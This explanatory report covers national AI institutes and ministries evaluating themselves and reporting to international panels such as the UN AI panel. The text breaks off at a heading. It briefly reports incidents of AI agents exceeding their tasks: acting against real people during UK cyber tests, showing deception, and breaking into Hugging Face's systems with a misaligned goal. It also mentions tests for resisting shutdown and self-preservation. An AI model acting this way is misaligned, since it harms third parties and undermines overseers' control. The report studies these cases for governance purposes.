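# National AI Institutes and Ministries as Self-Evaluating Bodies That Report to International Panels

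## What would self-evaluation by a national AI body involve?

A national AI body is a part of government that works on artificial intelligence. Some of these bodies develop technical standards, some test AI models for dangerous abilities, and others make policy. In a self-evaluation, such a body or its country assesses its own AI systems, rules or capacity before anyone from outside checks the assessment. An international panel could in principle collect and compare these assessments. Parts of that arrangement exist, but governments appear to have no general duty to report to a panel on AI.

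Such reports are worth having because AI models cross borders far more easily than the ability to examine them. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly (the UN Panel). Most governments therefore oversee systems that others built, and the Panel concluded that most can neither inspect nor audit the systems they depend on. Even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. When government experts do get access, they mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

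An international panel has the same difficulty. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that official scientific reports have usually relied on peer-reviewed research and data from member states. But much of the important research in AI is published without peer review, and nobody systematically collects information on what current systems can do or how they affect people. Existing research comes mostly from rich, English-language settings.

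### Three kinds of national AI body

An AI standards institute, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops measurement methods and technical standards for AI, often as a unit of a national measurement institute. Such institutes typically publish guidance for others on how to test.

An AI safety or security institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It employs researchers and engineers, runs experiments and publishes at least some of the results.

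An AI ministry is a government department or minister's office that works mainly on AI policy. It prepares strategies and laws, and may also be responsible for promoting the country's AI industry.

These categories overlap in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models and can also penalise developers and demand information from them.

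### Three meanings of self-evaluation

In its most familiar sense, self-evaluation means that the national body tests AI systems that people in its country build or use. The "self" is the country, since the institute is judging somebody else's product. The institute runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and produces a technical report that gives a score, a margin of error, the exact version of the model and the limits of the result. The UN Panel argues that evaluators should test the deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, surroundings and users. On that view, even a country with no AI developers has plenty of systems to evaluate.

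Conflicts of interest in this kind of testing have two sources. A government may want a domestic firm's model to do well, and an institute that relies on a developer for access to unreleased models has a reason not to annoy that developer. Guidance from Canada's safety institute, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of the industry ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with whoever made or deployed the system.

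A government can also assess its own AI laws and institutions. The ministry writes a narrative or completes a questionnaire on the laws in force, the staff and the budget. This creates a conflict of interest, because officials are judging their own or their colleagues' work, including laws they drafted. They can also satisfy most questionnaires by counting things. The UN Panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use and little measurement of their real effects, with some instruments tracking only what governments put in.

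Outsiders can attempt a similar assessment without the ministry's help, so the ministry doesn't control what it says. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers using public searches. Its criteria include whether anyone in the country has released an AI safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) and whether a public institution runs an evaluation service. But a public search will not find an unpublished inspection or a regulator's unfilled posts, and criteria like these measure whether something exists more than whether it works.

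An institute's own competence and failures are the hardest things for it to assess candidly. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision, had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. This went well beyond their task, and the press covered it, including Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it described its repairs in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026): tighter limits on the agents' internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluations.

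In that self-evaluation, the institute admitted a failure and reported a remedy, which is valuable. But because the institute is judging itself and its reputation depends on the result, an outside reader cannot tell from such an account whether other tests also went wrong. The UK institute also does not have to disclose every weakness in its position. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses the institute access to a model before release.

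*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers' safety reports present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, a practice it traces to nuclear and aviation safety. The practice isn't specific to companies, so an institute could adopt it in its own reports as a partial remedy.

A government that does any one of these activities could truthfully announce that it evaluates its own AI, so a panel would need to know which activity the government meant.

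### From a national test to a panel's finding

Institutes first agree on a common method. Each country then makes its assessment, an outside reviewer checks it, and an international panel combines the results.

The common method is most developed for tests of AI models. It is meant to make data comparable, so that a difference between two countries' figures reflects what they measured rather than how each measured it. The testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). In July 2026 they completed their first guidance, the Network's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on a draft NIST guide.

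Under the guidance, evaluators should keep results comparable by always grading answers with the same criteria and the same graders. How they obtain the answers can vary with the purpose. If they want to learn the most that each model can do, they may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the results would then reflect the choice of prompt rather than the models' abilities. An evaluator who adjusts prompts along the way should record each change and its effect.

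The guidance is fairly narrow, covering automated tests, mostly of capability, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also doesn't help a ministry assess a law. The UK institute wrote in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members expect agreement on methods to make their results more comparable. They plan to work on agents next.

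Governments control national assessment more fully than any other step, and they decide what to disclose from it. ISED's guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result but nothing that would help an attacker. Trusted parties, such as other governments' institutes, may see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full detail of any weakness to fix it. An international panel that publishes everything it uses would not fit easily into either of the first two groups, because it might need the detail that trusted parties see but would make that detail public.

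The outside check is an external evaluation by people who do not answer to the body they assess. It counts as peer review when those people come from counterpart bodies in other countries. For AI, such checks are still largely proposals. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* summarises a February 2024 workshop at which participants discussed minimum standards that states would enforce at home, possibly with the UN auditing that enforcement. They expected enforcement to be the hardest part, partly because of state sovereignty and partly because some countries have far fewer resources than others.

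An international panel already synthesises evidence on AI safety, but it doesn't receive regular national assessments. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first edition, which the UK government commissioned, relied on published sources and could not take in classified or proprietary data. Governments also want assessments that take account of political realities, whereas scientists need freedom from political influence. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between these needs fragile in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. National reports would shift that balance towards political concerns.

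### An illustration: Sarovia

Sarovia, a country invented for illustration, has no notable AI company. Its rural clinics use a foreign chatbot to answer patients' questions in Sarovian, a language with little text online. The government has an AI ministry and a safety institute with 20 staff.

The institute agrees with its foreign counterparts on a type of medical question, a scoring guide and rules for recording prompts. Sarovian doctors write 100 questions of that type, and the chatbot answers 83 of them correctly. The clinics need to know how it would do on other questions of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval for 83 out of 100 runs from 74% to 89%. ISED's guidance uses this same calculation as an example.

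A neighbouring country reports 87 out of 100. If each country drew its questions independently, the 4-point gap between their scores is too small to rank them, because the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points. Each country would need roughly 600 questions for a gap of that size to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

Meanwhile the ministry writes its own part, in which it has to state that no Sarovian law obliges clinics to report the chatbot's errors. The official writing this also drafted the law. The institute adds a page about itself, disclosing that its automatic grader disagreed with the doctors on 6 of the 50 answers they checked by hand and that one of its testers used to work for the chatbot's supplier.

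Two specialists from another country's institute then visit. They rerun the test with questions the Sarovians had kept private so that no developer could train a model on them. They also find that the supplier has updated the chatbot since the original test, so the score of 83 is for a version no clinic still uses. Sarovia publishes the specialists' comments alongside its report.

A panel with 30 reports of this quality could say something useful about medical accuracy in languages with little online text. It could not rank Sarovia against its neighbour, and could compare the two countries' laws only if both ministries had answered the same questions.

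### Why build on national bodies, and why not?

The case for national bodies depends in large part on access to models. A parliament can give its own institute the legal right to examine a model, but an international panel has no obvious way to obtain that right. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, contrasts the EU's AI Office, which is legally guaranteed extensive access, with bodies elsewhere that have no such guarantee.

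The UK institute lacks legal powers of access and depends on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how unreliable that goodwill can be. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The argument from legal access therefore applies only to institutes whose access is backed by law, and even those may struggle when the developer and its most powerful regulator are in another country.

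Secrecy is a stronger argument for national bodies. Some tests involve weapons or cyberattacks, and only government staff with the right clearance may handle the material. Governments are unlikely to share it with an international panel of scientists from rival states. But secrecy also makes outside checks harder, because foreign reviewers who cannot see the questions or answers must either trust the national body's result or check only its procedures.

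National bodies also know the local languages and how people use AI locally. The UN Panel cites machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An evaluator working in English would miss such errors. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and misuse takes local forms, such as scams built around East African mobile money. The Panel suggests national and regional safety institutes as one way to build capacity.

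Sovereignty is another reason for self-evaluation. A government that would turn away foreign inspectors may accept findings from its own institute, and it is more likely to act on an international report that it helped produce. Pouget and colleagues made the second argument for involving member states in the UN's process. They also warned that political interests can dilute the findings, and noted that critics have accused the UN's climate panel of making optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

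The main objection to the scheme is that governments are self-interested. A government that has promised voters a thriving AI industry, or told its allies that its safeguards work, has reasons to report good news. It can do so without lying, by testing the systems it expects to pass, leaving an awkward question off the form, or publishing late.

The other objection is that national bodies differ in skill. Public institutes compete for staff with AI companies that pay much more, and not every country can afford to evaluate the latest systems. The UN Panel cites UN trade and development figures showing that fewer than a third of developing countries have even a national AI strategy. A weak institute and a strong one can fill in the same template and produce tables that look alike. Many of the countries that researchers know least about would probably send no report, so a panel that relied on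 national reports could be left with the same gaps it had hoped to fill.

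## Which national AI bodies exist, and what may they do?

By late 2026 about a dozen governments had set up, or decided to set up, a body to test advanced AI models. Only the European Union's AI Office has legal powers of its own over the companies that build the models, and the other bodies depend on those companies' cooperation.

The table lists the main examples, along with three governments that have a minister or ministry for AI. Its last column covers only each body's own legal powers, and leaves out the pressure that governments can put on developers through purchasing or other regulators.

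| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Main task | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (science ministry before July 2026) | No statute | Testing advanced models | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Evaluation methods and guidance | No |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Framework Act | Testing and research | No |
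| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Research on testing | No |
| Canada's Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute | November 2024, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry | Government programme | Research and evaluation | No |
| Australia AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | Government decision | Testing and advice to regulators | No |
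| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | NIST | Direction from the commerce secretary | Guidelines, voluntary standards, testing | No |
| France's INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision | Coordinating existing state laboratories | No |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision; powers in the AI Act | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models | Yes |
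| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Government programme | Coordinating research partners | No |
| Kenya's AI commissioner | Proposed in a February 2026 bill | Not yet in existence | Bill | Regulating AI | Only if the bill passes |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Group of research organisations | Association | Research exchange and representation abroad | No |
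| Germany's AI Security Institute | Decided on in June 2026 | Undecided in September 2026 | National Security Council decision | Analysing advanced models | No power so far |
| UAE minister for AI | October 2017 | Federal cabinet | Cabinet appointment | Policy | Other UAE bodies hold the powers |
| Canada's minister for AI | May 2025 | Federal cabinet | Cabinet appointment | Policy | No general AI law to enforce |
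| Kazakhstan's AI ministry | September 2025 | Government | Presidential decree | AI and digital policy | Only under laws it administers |

### Institutes that mainly test models

The UK institute is the oldest. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, traces it to a taskforce that the government created in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise that the government could examine new models before release. The institute's staff now test what models can do, attack them to find weaknesses and check how well their safeguards hold. They also measure "human uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

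The institute has no statutory mandate, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI rules outside the United States and China. If its researchers find a dangerous ability in a company's model, they can't make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit to more tests. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) adds that a company can mention the government's tests in its own safety report without disclosing the results.

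For most of its life the AI Security Institute was a directorate of the science ministry. In July 2026 the prime minister decided to move it to the Cabinet Office and divide the science ministry's work among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute's website still names the science ministry as its host. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that ministers have since said they are still considering whether to use a cyber security bill to govern how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that a legal right to see models would need new legislation.

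Some of the other testing institutes are not directly part of a ministry. Japan's belongs to a public technology agency, Korea's to a state research institute and Singapore's to a university. Schwab and colleagues found that these three, like the Canadian and Australian institutes, have no enforcement powers.

Korea's AI Framework Act requires companies to assess and manage risks, but the country's AI testing institute has no power to enforce it. The institute and the ministry would therefore both need to write Korea's report to an international panel, since the institute would know how models performed in its tests and the ministry would know whether companies had complied with the law.

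The Japanese government influences AI companies mostly by setting conditions on what it buys. A June 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to have their systems tested before release and again after a major update. The guideline is not law and doesn't apply to companies that sell only to the public. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers recorded the legal form of each rule, so they would have missed this without the interview, as would a panel that asked governments only about their statutes.

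Singapore publishes testing methods and lets companies decide whether to use them. Its AI Verify framework is one of the few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks that testers should try. The government's one firm commitment, made in its 2023 national strategy, is to test the most advanced models itself.

According to an expert in Canada, one body there runs academic research programmes and another does research at the government's direction. The expert also said that the national research council had been advertising for a role in evaluating the most advanced models, and didn't expect a general AI law. Canada has a voluntary code for developers, but it has little effect because the main developers of the most advanced models haven't signed it.

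Australia's federal institute would have trouble describing the whole country's rules. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Australian provisions on testing AI, 13 of which came from the state of New South Wales. State agencies there have to check whether they can shut a system down without it resisting, and whether it deceives people or tries to preserve itself. A national report that covered only federal policy would leave out some of the country's most specific testing requirements.

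### Bodies tied to a measurement institute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) openly states that the centre's aims abroad include reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests in the Network. Other members can still use the centre's methods, but they have reason to check whether a proposed standard favours American products.

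The US government can also do more than the centre's formal mandate covers. The White House interrupted the UK institute's access to new models with only a request.

France's INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, is a joint programme of existing state bodies. The national metrology laboratory, the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a government unit that analyses digital platforms all take part. People used to calibrating instruments and publishing margins of error therefore work on the same programme as people who study attacks. INESIA has no enforcement powers because in France, as in the rest of the EU, those belong to the AI Office.

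### A regulator with its own testers

The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If such a model carries "systemic risk", the developer has to test it by trying to make it misbehave. The AI Office can demand information, impose fines, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it.

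The Act is the strictest system that Schwab and colleagues studied, but it still lets developers do the required testing themselves instead of hiring an outside tester. The AI Office would therefore mostly report on companies' tests of their own products, plus whatever it had chosen to check.

The law also determines which models the AI Office would report on. The EU presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, although the developer can try to rebut this. Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also requires that the model be state of the art and the risk severe enough. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but fall outside Korea's category. If the EU and Korea both reported on "the most powerful models in use", they would be describing different sets of models.

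### Newer and looser arrangements

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute to analyse the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. In September, four cities were competing to host it, and Wählisch wrote that the government had yet to settle its mandate and its relationship with other agencies. The digital industry association Bitkom wants the institute to research threats to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also study privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing. An institute on Bitkom's model would have little to report to an international panel about how AI affects ordinary Germans.

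Wählisch worries mainly that nobody has decided what happens after the institute finds a serious danger. Germany has a cybersecurity office and a network regulator, and the EU has the AI Office, but no rule yet determines when the institute must alert them or which authority can demand a correction.

India's institute coordinates universities and other research partners. Like Singapore, India mostly publishes guidance that companies don't have to follow. In 2025, a committee of its central bank recommended adversarial testing and independent audits for AI in finance, but the bank hasn't made them binding.

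It is unclear whether Kenya has an institute. Kenya belongs to the Network, and Wählisch lists it among the countries with an institute, but it isn't one of the eleven jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues identified an evaluation body. They counted only bodies that a law or policy document names, so they could have missed an informal one. The Kenyan bill, which was still in committee at the end of July 2026, would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

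Chinese research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, and it has acted as a counterpart to other countries' institutes in talks abroad. It is not a government agency, so it only loosely fits the definition of a national AI body. Its members could supply a panel with test results, but the panel would need to know which member ran each test and whether the Chinese government endorsed the result.

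### Ministries and ministers

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Canada did the same in May 2025. Kazakhstan created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in September 2025. The UK now also has a minister for AI. These offices usually leave testing to others.

Another part of government often has more power over AI than the AI ministry does. In the Emirates, the federal ministry's ethics principles are advisory. The strictest testing duties come from the central bank, which tells licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. This is also formally guidance, but an institution that ignores it risks its licence. In June 2026 the Emirates also created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which has enforcement powers.

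Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments had created only 31 of them specifically for AI, and only four of those 31 have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the Emirates and the proposed Kenyan commissioner. Most of the authority lies with older ministries and with regulators of finance, data protection, elections or online content. To report fully on a country's rules, a minister for AI would have to collect material from all of them, including regulators who don't answer to the minister.

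### What could each kind of body report on?

A testing institute could report on what models can do, how well their safeguards hold up and how they perform in local languages. A standards institute could report on testing methods, such as how much a score changes when testers reword the question. Neither would judge government policy, although a standards institute would have an interest in defending methods it had written.

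A ministry would report on laws, budgets and strategies, so it would clearly be evaluating its own policy. The AI Office would be in a similar position if it reported on how well the AI Act works, because a poor result could mean that its own staff had enforced the Act badly. It could report much more impartially on a particular model, since its reputation doesn't depend on whether that model is safe.

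In the UK, AI testing and policy have become less separate. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for AI strategy, the civil service's adoption of AI and the AI Security Institute, which tests AI. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the taskforce that drives the government's AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If the institute found that a chatbot adopted by the civil service leaked personal data, the department publishing the finding would be the one that had promoted the chatbot. Leung's dual role could also help, since the testers' warnings would reach policymakers much faster.

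Ministers already present test results alongside accounts of their government's response. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That figure came from the institute's tests. In the same statement, the minister described recent incidents, including the institute's own, and set out the government's response. A panel could use the measurement as evidence, but it would need someone else to judge whether the response was adequate.

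### How mandates have moved

Governments have changed the purpose of several of these bodies, usually without changing any law. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

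Kore and Dhawan, drawing on press reports, list the changes the institute made to its public documents. It changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removed references to AI causing unequal outcomes or harming individual welfare. It had named public accountability among the things it evaluated, but replaced this with keeping the public "safe and secure". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned that many harms to people and society could go unaddressed.

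The change narrowed the institute's work, but it still covers more than weapons and hacking. Its researchers have since published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. The clearest loss is in work on discrimination, so if a panel wanted to compare how AI systems in different countries treat ethnic minorities, the UK would have to send the request to another body.

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wählisch describes its new mission as giving more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. The center stayed inside NIST and kept its work on measurement, so the change affected its priorities more than its expertise. Canada has also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name, which now nearly matches the name the Network adopted in December 2025. Governments with very different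 views on AI risk can accept the words "measurement" and "evaluation", but these words are less specific than "safety" about which harms an institute will look for.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK to widen its institute's mandate again, so that it helps build a domestic industry of companies that test and certify AI. The institute would do this partly by setting the requirements those companies must meet to win government work. This would give it a purpose that doesn't depend on early access to models. But if the institute were responsible for making British testing companies succeed, it would find it harder to report that their tests were poor.

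None of these changes needed a vote in a legislature, because the institutes had no statute to amend. The lack of a statute also let ministers set them up quickly. But it is a practical problem for a panel that wants to follow a trend over ten years, because a new minister could end a series of measurements without the legislature's approval.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what governments outside the United States and China require. They studied 19 countries and territories and the EU, which they call "AI middle powers". None of them hosts a developer of the most advanced models. They include Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the UK.

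Five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators until 30 July 2026. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that set rules for risks specific to such systems. They found 101 such documents, including statutes, unpassed bills, guidelines and national strategies.

The researchers then divided each document into provisions, usually one per section. A provision counted under "evaluation and verification" only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what. For each of these, they recorded the type of test, what is tested, when, by whom, and whether the tester is independent. The researchers used an AI model, Claude Opus, to propose the codes for about four-fifths of the study's records. A researcher checked every one against the original text,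 and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

Of the 136 provisions found on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment, 30 allow an independent third party to evaluate, 30 require a national authority to evaluate, and 23 set up a means of evaluation without requiring anyone to use it. These figures add up to more than 136 because some provisions fall into more than one group. For example, a clause that told hospitals to test a chatbot themselves or hire an auditor would count as both self-assessment and third-party assessment.

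"Self-assessment" here means a developer testing its own model, a company testing a system it has bought, or a government agency testing a tool it uses, which is narrower than national self-evaluation. The 90 provisions show that a national report would often rest on information from the companies and agencies with the most to lose from a bad result, but they don't show that countries are already assessing themselves. Governments that want an independent tester have usually borrowed the idea from financial supervision or data protection.

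Twenty-three provisions create machinery such as safety institutes, testing toolkits and supervised trial schemes. One of them, in a Nigerian bill that hasn't passed, comes close to self-evaluation by a ministry. It would require the minister to publish a yearly report on compliance and on AI's effects in different sectors.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and four of those require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in Korea. However, Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about Korea. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers, so the EU's duty is the safer example.

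The counts have other limits. A long guideline with many sections produces more provisions than a short, strict law, so a high count doesn't mean strong regulation. The researchers read the rules but, apart from what a few experts told them, had no information on whether anyone followed them. They chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also left out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules and where several testing institutes do much of their work. The individual provision records are available only on request, so outsiders can't easily check the totals.

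Most of the provisions name a kind of test without specifying a benchmark, a threshold or what counts as failure. This would affect almost any national report, because a government could truthfully say that companies had carried out every test its guidelines call for without a panel knowing whether any of the systems had passed.

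## Which international panels could receive their reports?

No international body on AI has the right to demand a report from a government. The UN Panel is the most plausible recipient because it has members from every region and presents its findings to all UN member states. But its job is to summarise existing research. The other candidates write similar summaries, develop test methods, collect policy documents or have barely been set up.

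| Body | Who appoints it or takes part | What it produces | Where its evidence comes from | What reports governments owe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts from the Secretary-General's list | Annual report and thematic briefs | Existing research and informal consultation | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts write it; governments nominate advisers | Regular report on general-purpose AI | Published literature | None |
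| The Network | Testing bodies of nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance | Its members' technical work | None |
| OECD | Member governments | Policy database, principles and analysis | Government contacts and OECD staff | No binding duty to evaluate their own AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by August 2026 | No reports so far | Not settled | No known duty |
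| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for comparison | Member governments elect its leaders and nominate authors | Assessments, and methods for counting emissions | Published literature | None; emissions reports go to a UN treaty secretariat |

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at UN University, suggested national self-evaluation for the Panel in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025). She argued that a global summary of risks cannot show whether a particular country's rules protect people. To find that out, the Panel could ask standards institutes, risk institutes or ministries to evaluate their own countries under common guidance, and then combine the results. Alternatively, an observatory such as the OECD's or UNESCO's could assess the countries itself. Fournier-Tombs expected the Panel to begin with its own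 global assessment and add national assessments later. So far it has taken only the first step.

### What the UN Panel may ask for

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel its powers and tasks it with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must issue one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. These should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

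The resolution has no clause on requesting national data or on governments reporting to the Panel. It does allow the Panel to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. A Panel member could therefore ask an AI ministry for its figures, as any researcher could, but the ministry would not have to reply.

Published results are easier to use because a test report that an institute has released counts as existing research. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already draws on such work. It cites an experiment that researchers at the UK institute ran with university colleagues and published in *Science* when it discusses whether chatbots can change voters' minds. An institute's results can therefore reach the Panel without any reporting duty, but only if the institute chooses to publish them.

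The resolution also limits the Panel to "the non-military domain". The Panel takes this to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. Some national reports would be hard to divide into military and non-military parts. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is relevant to both criminals and armies, and a government that disliked the result could keep it from the Panel by calling the test military.

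### Who sits on the Panel

The Secretary-General chose the 40 candidates after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China have two each. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The Japanese member therefore doesn't speak for Japan, and having a citizen on the Panel doesn't commit Japan to anything.

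The General Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine explained that it supported the Panel but objected to the Russian-nominated expert's ties to Russian state institutions.

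The US representative called the Panel and its companion forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". US opposition is a serious obstacle to national reporting because American institutions produced more than half of the notable AI models that the Panel counted for 2025. Institutes elsewhere could still test those models once they were on sale, but would find it much harder to report on unreleased models or on what happened inside the companies.

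The British representative voted in favour and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The Panel would need such rules even more if it received national reports. Its members would have to decide, for example, how much weight to give a ministry's unpublished inspection figures when a journal article contradicted them.

### What the Panel has produced

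The Panel wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting in March 2026. It met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. The members broadly agree with the text, but none has to endorse every point. The United Nations (2026) described the report in a press release as a foundation for the first comprehensive report, due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found little evidence on how well AI governance instruments work, so it plans a thematic brief on these instruments and how to evaluate them. Ministries could help, because they hold records of inspections, complaints and penalties that seldom appear in academic papers. The Panel would need these records as well as the ministries' conclusions, because the ministries have a conflict of interest.

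The Panel has already issued briefs on other subjects. In September it assessed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. It also found that basic cybersecurity was lacking, and that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

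The incident happened in the summer and the brief appeared on 21 September, so the Panel can respond much faster than an annual reporting cycle would allow. After an incident like this, a national institute with good access to the developer could add its own evidence, if the developer or the law allowed the institute to share it.

The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, from November, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. Its stated purpose is to inform governments as they assess their own capacity. The brief notes that test questions written with native speakers let a country check how well an AI system works in the country's language. This comes close to recommending self-evaluation, but governments would use the results at home and need not send them to the Panel.

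### Who would handle the paperwork?

Reports from national bodies would create a lot of work that the Panel's present staff were not hired to do. Someone would have to notice that a country had skipped a question, ask the ministry about it and work out whether the answer made sense. The Panel's members have careers elsewhere, and their secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates, helps with logistics, administration and drafting but does not direct the scientific work.

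Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments meant to confine the UN to administrative and logistical support, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. If the secretariat began questioning ministries about their reports, it would have far more influence over the evidence than those governments intended.

The Panel's funding would also create a conflict of interest. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. For the preliminary report, the Panel's secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. If all countries reported, the Panel would judge submissions from three of its four named donors. Disclosure makes this conflict visible but doesn't remove it,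 so regular UN funding would be safer.

### The Global Dialogue

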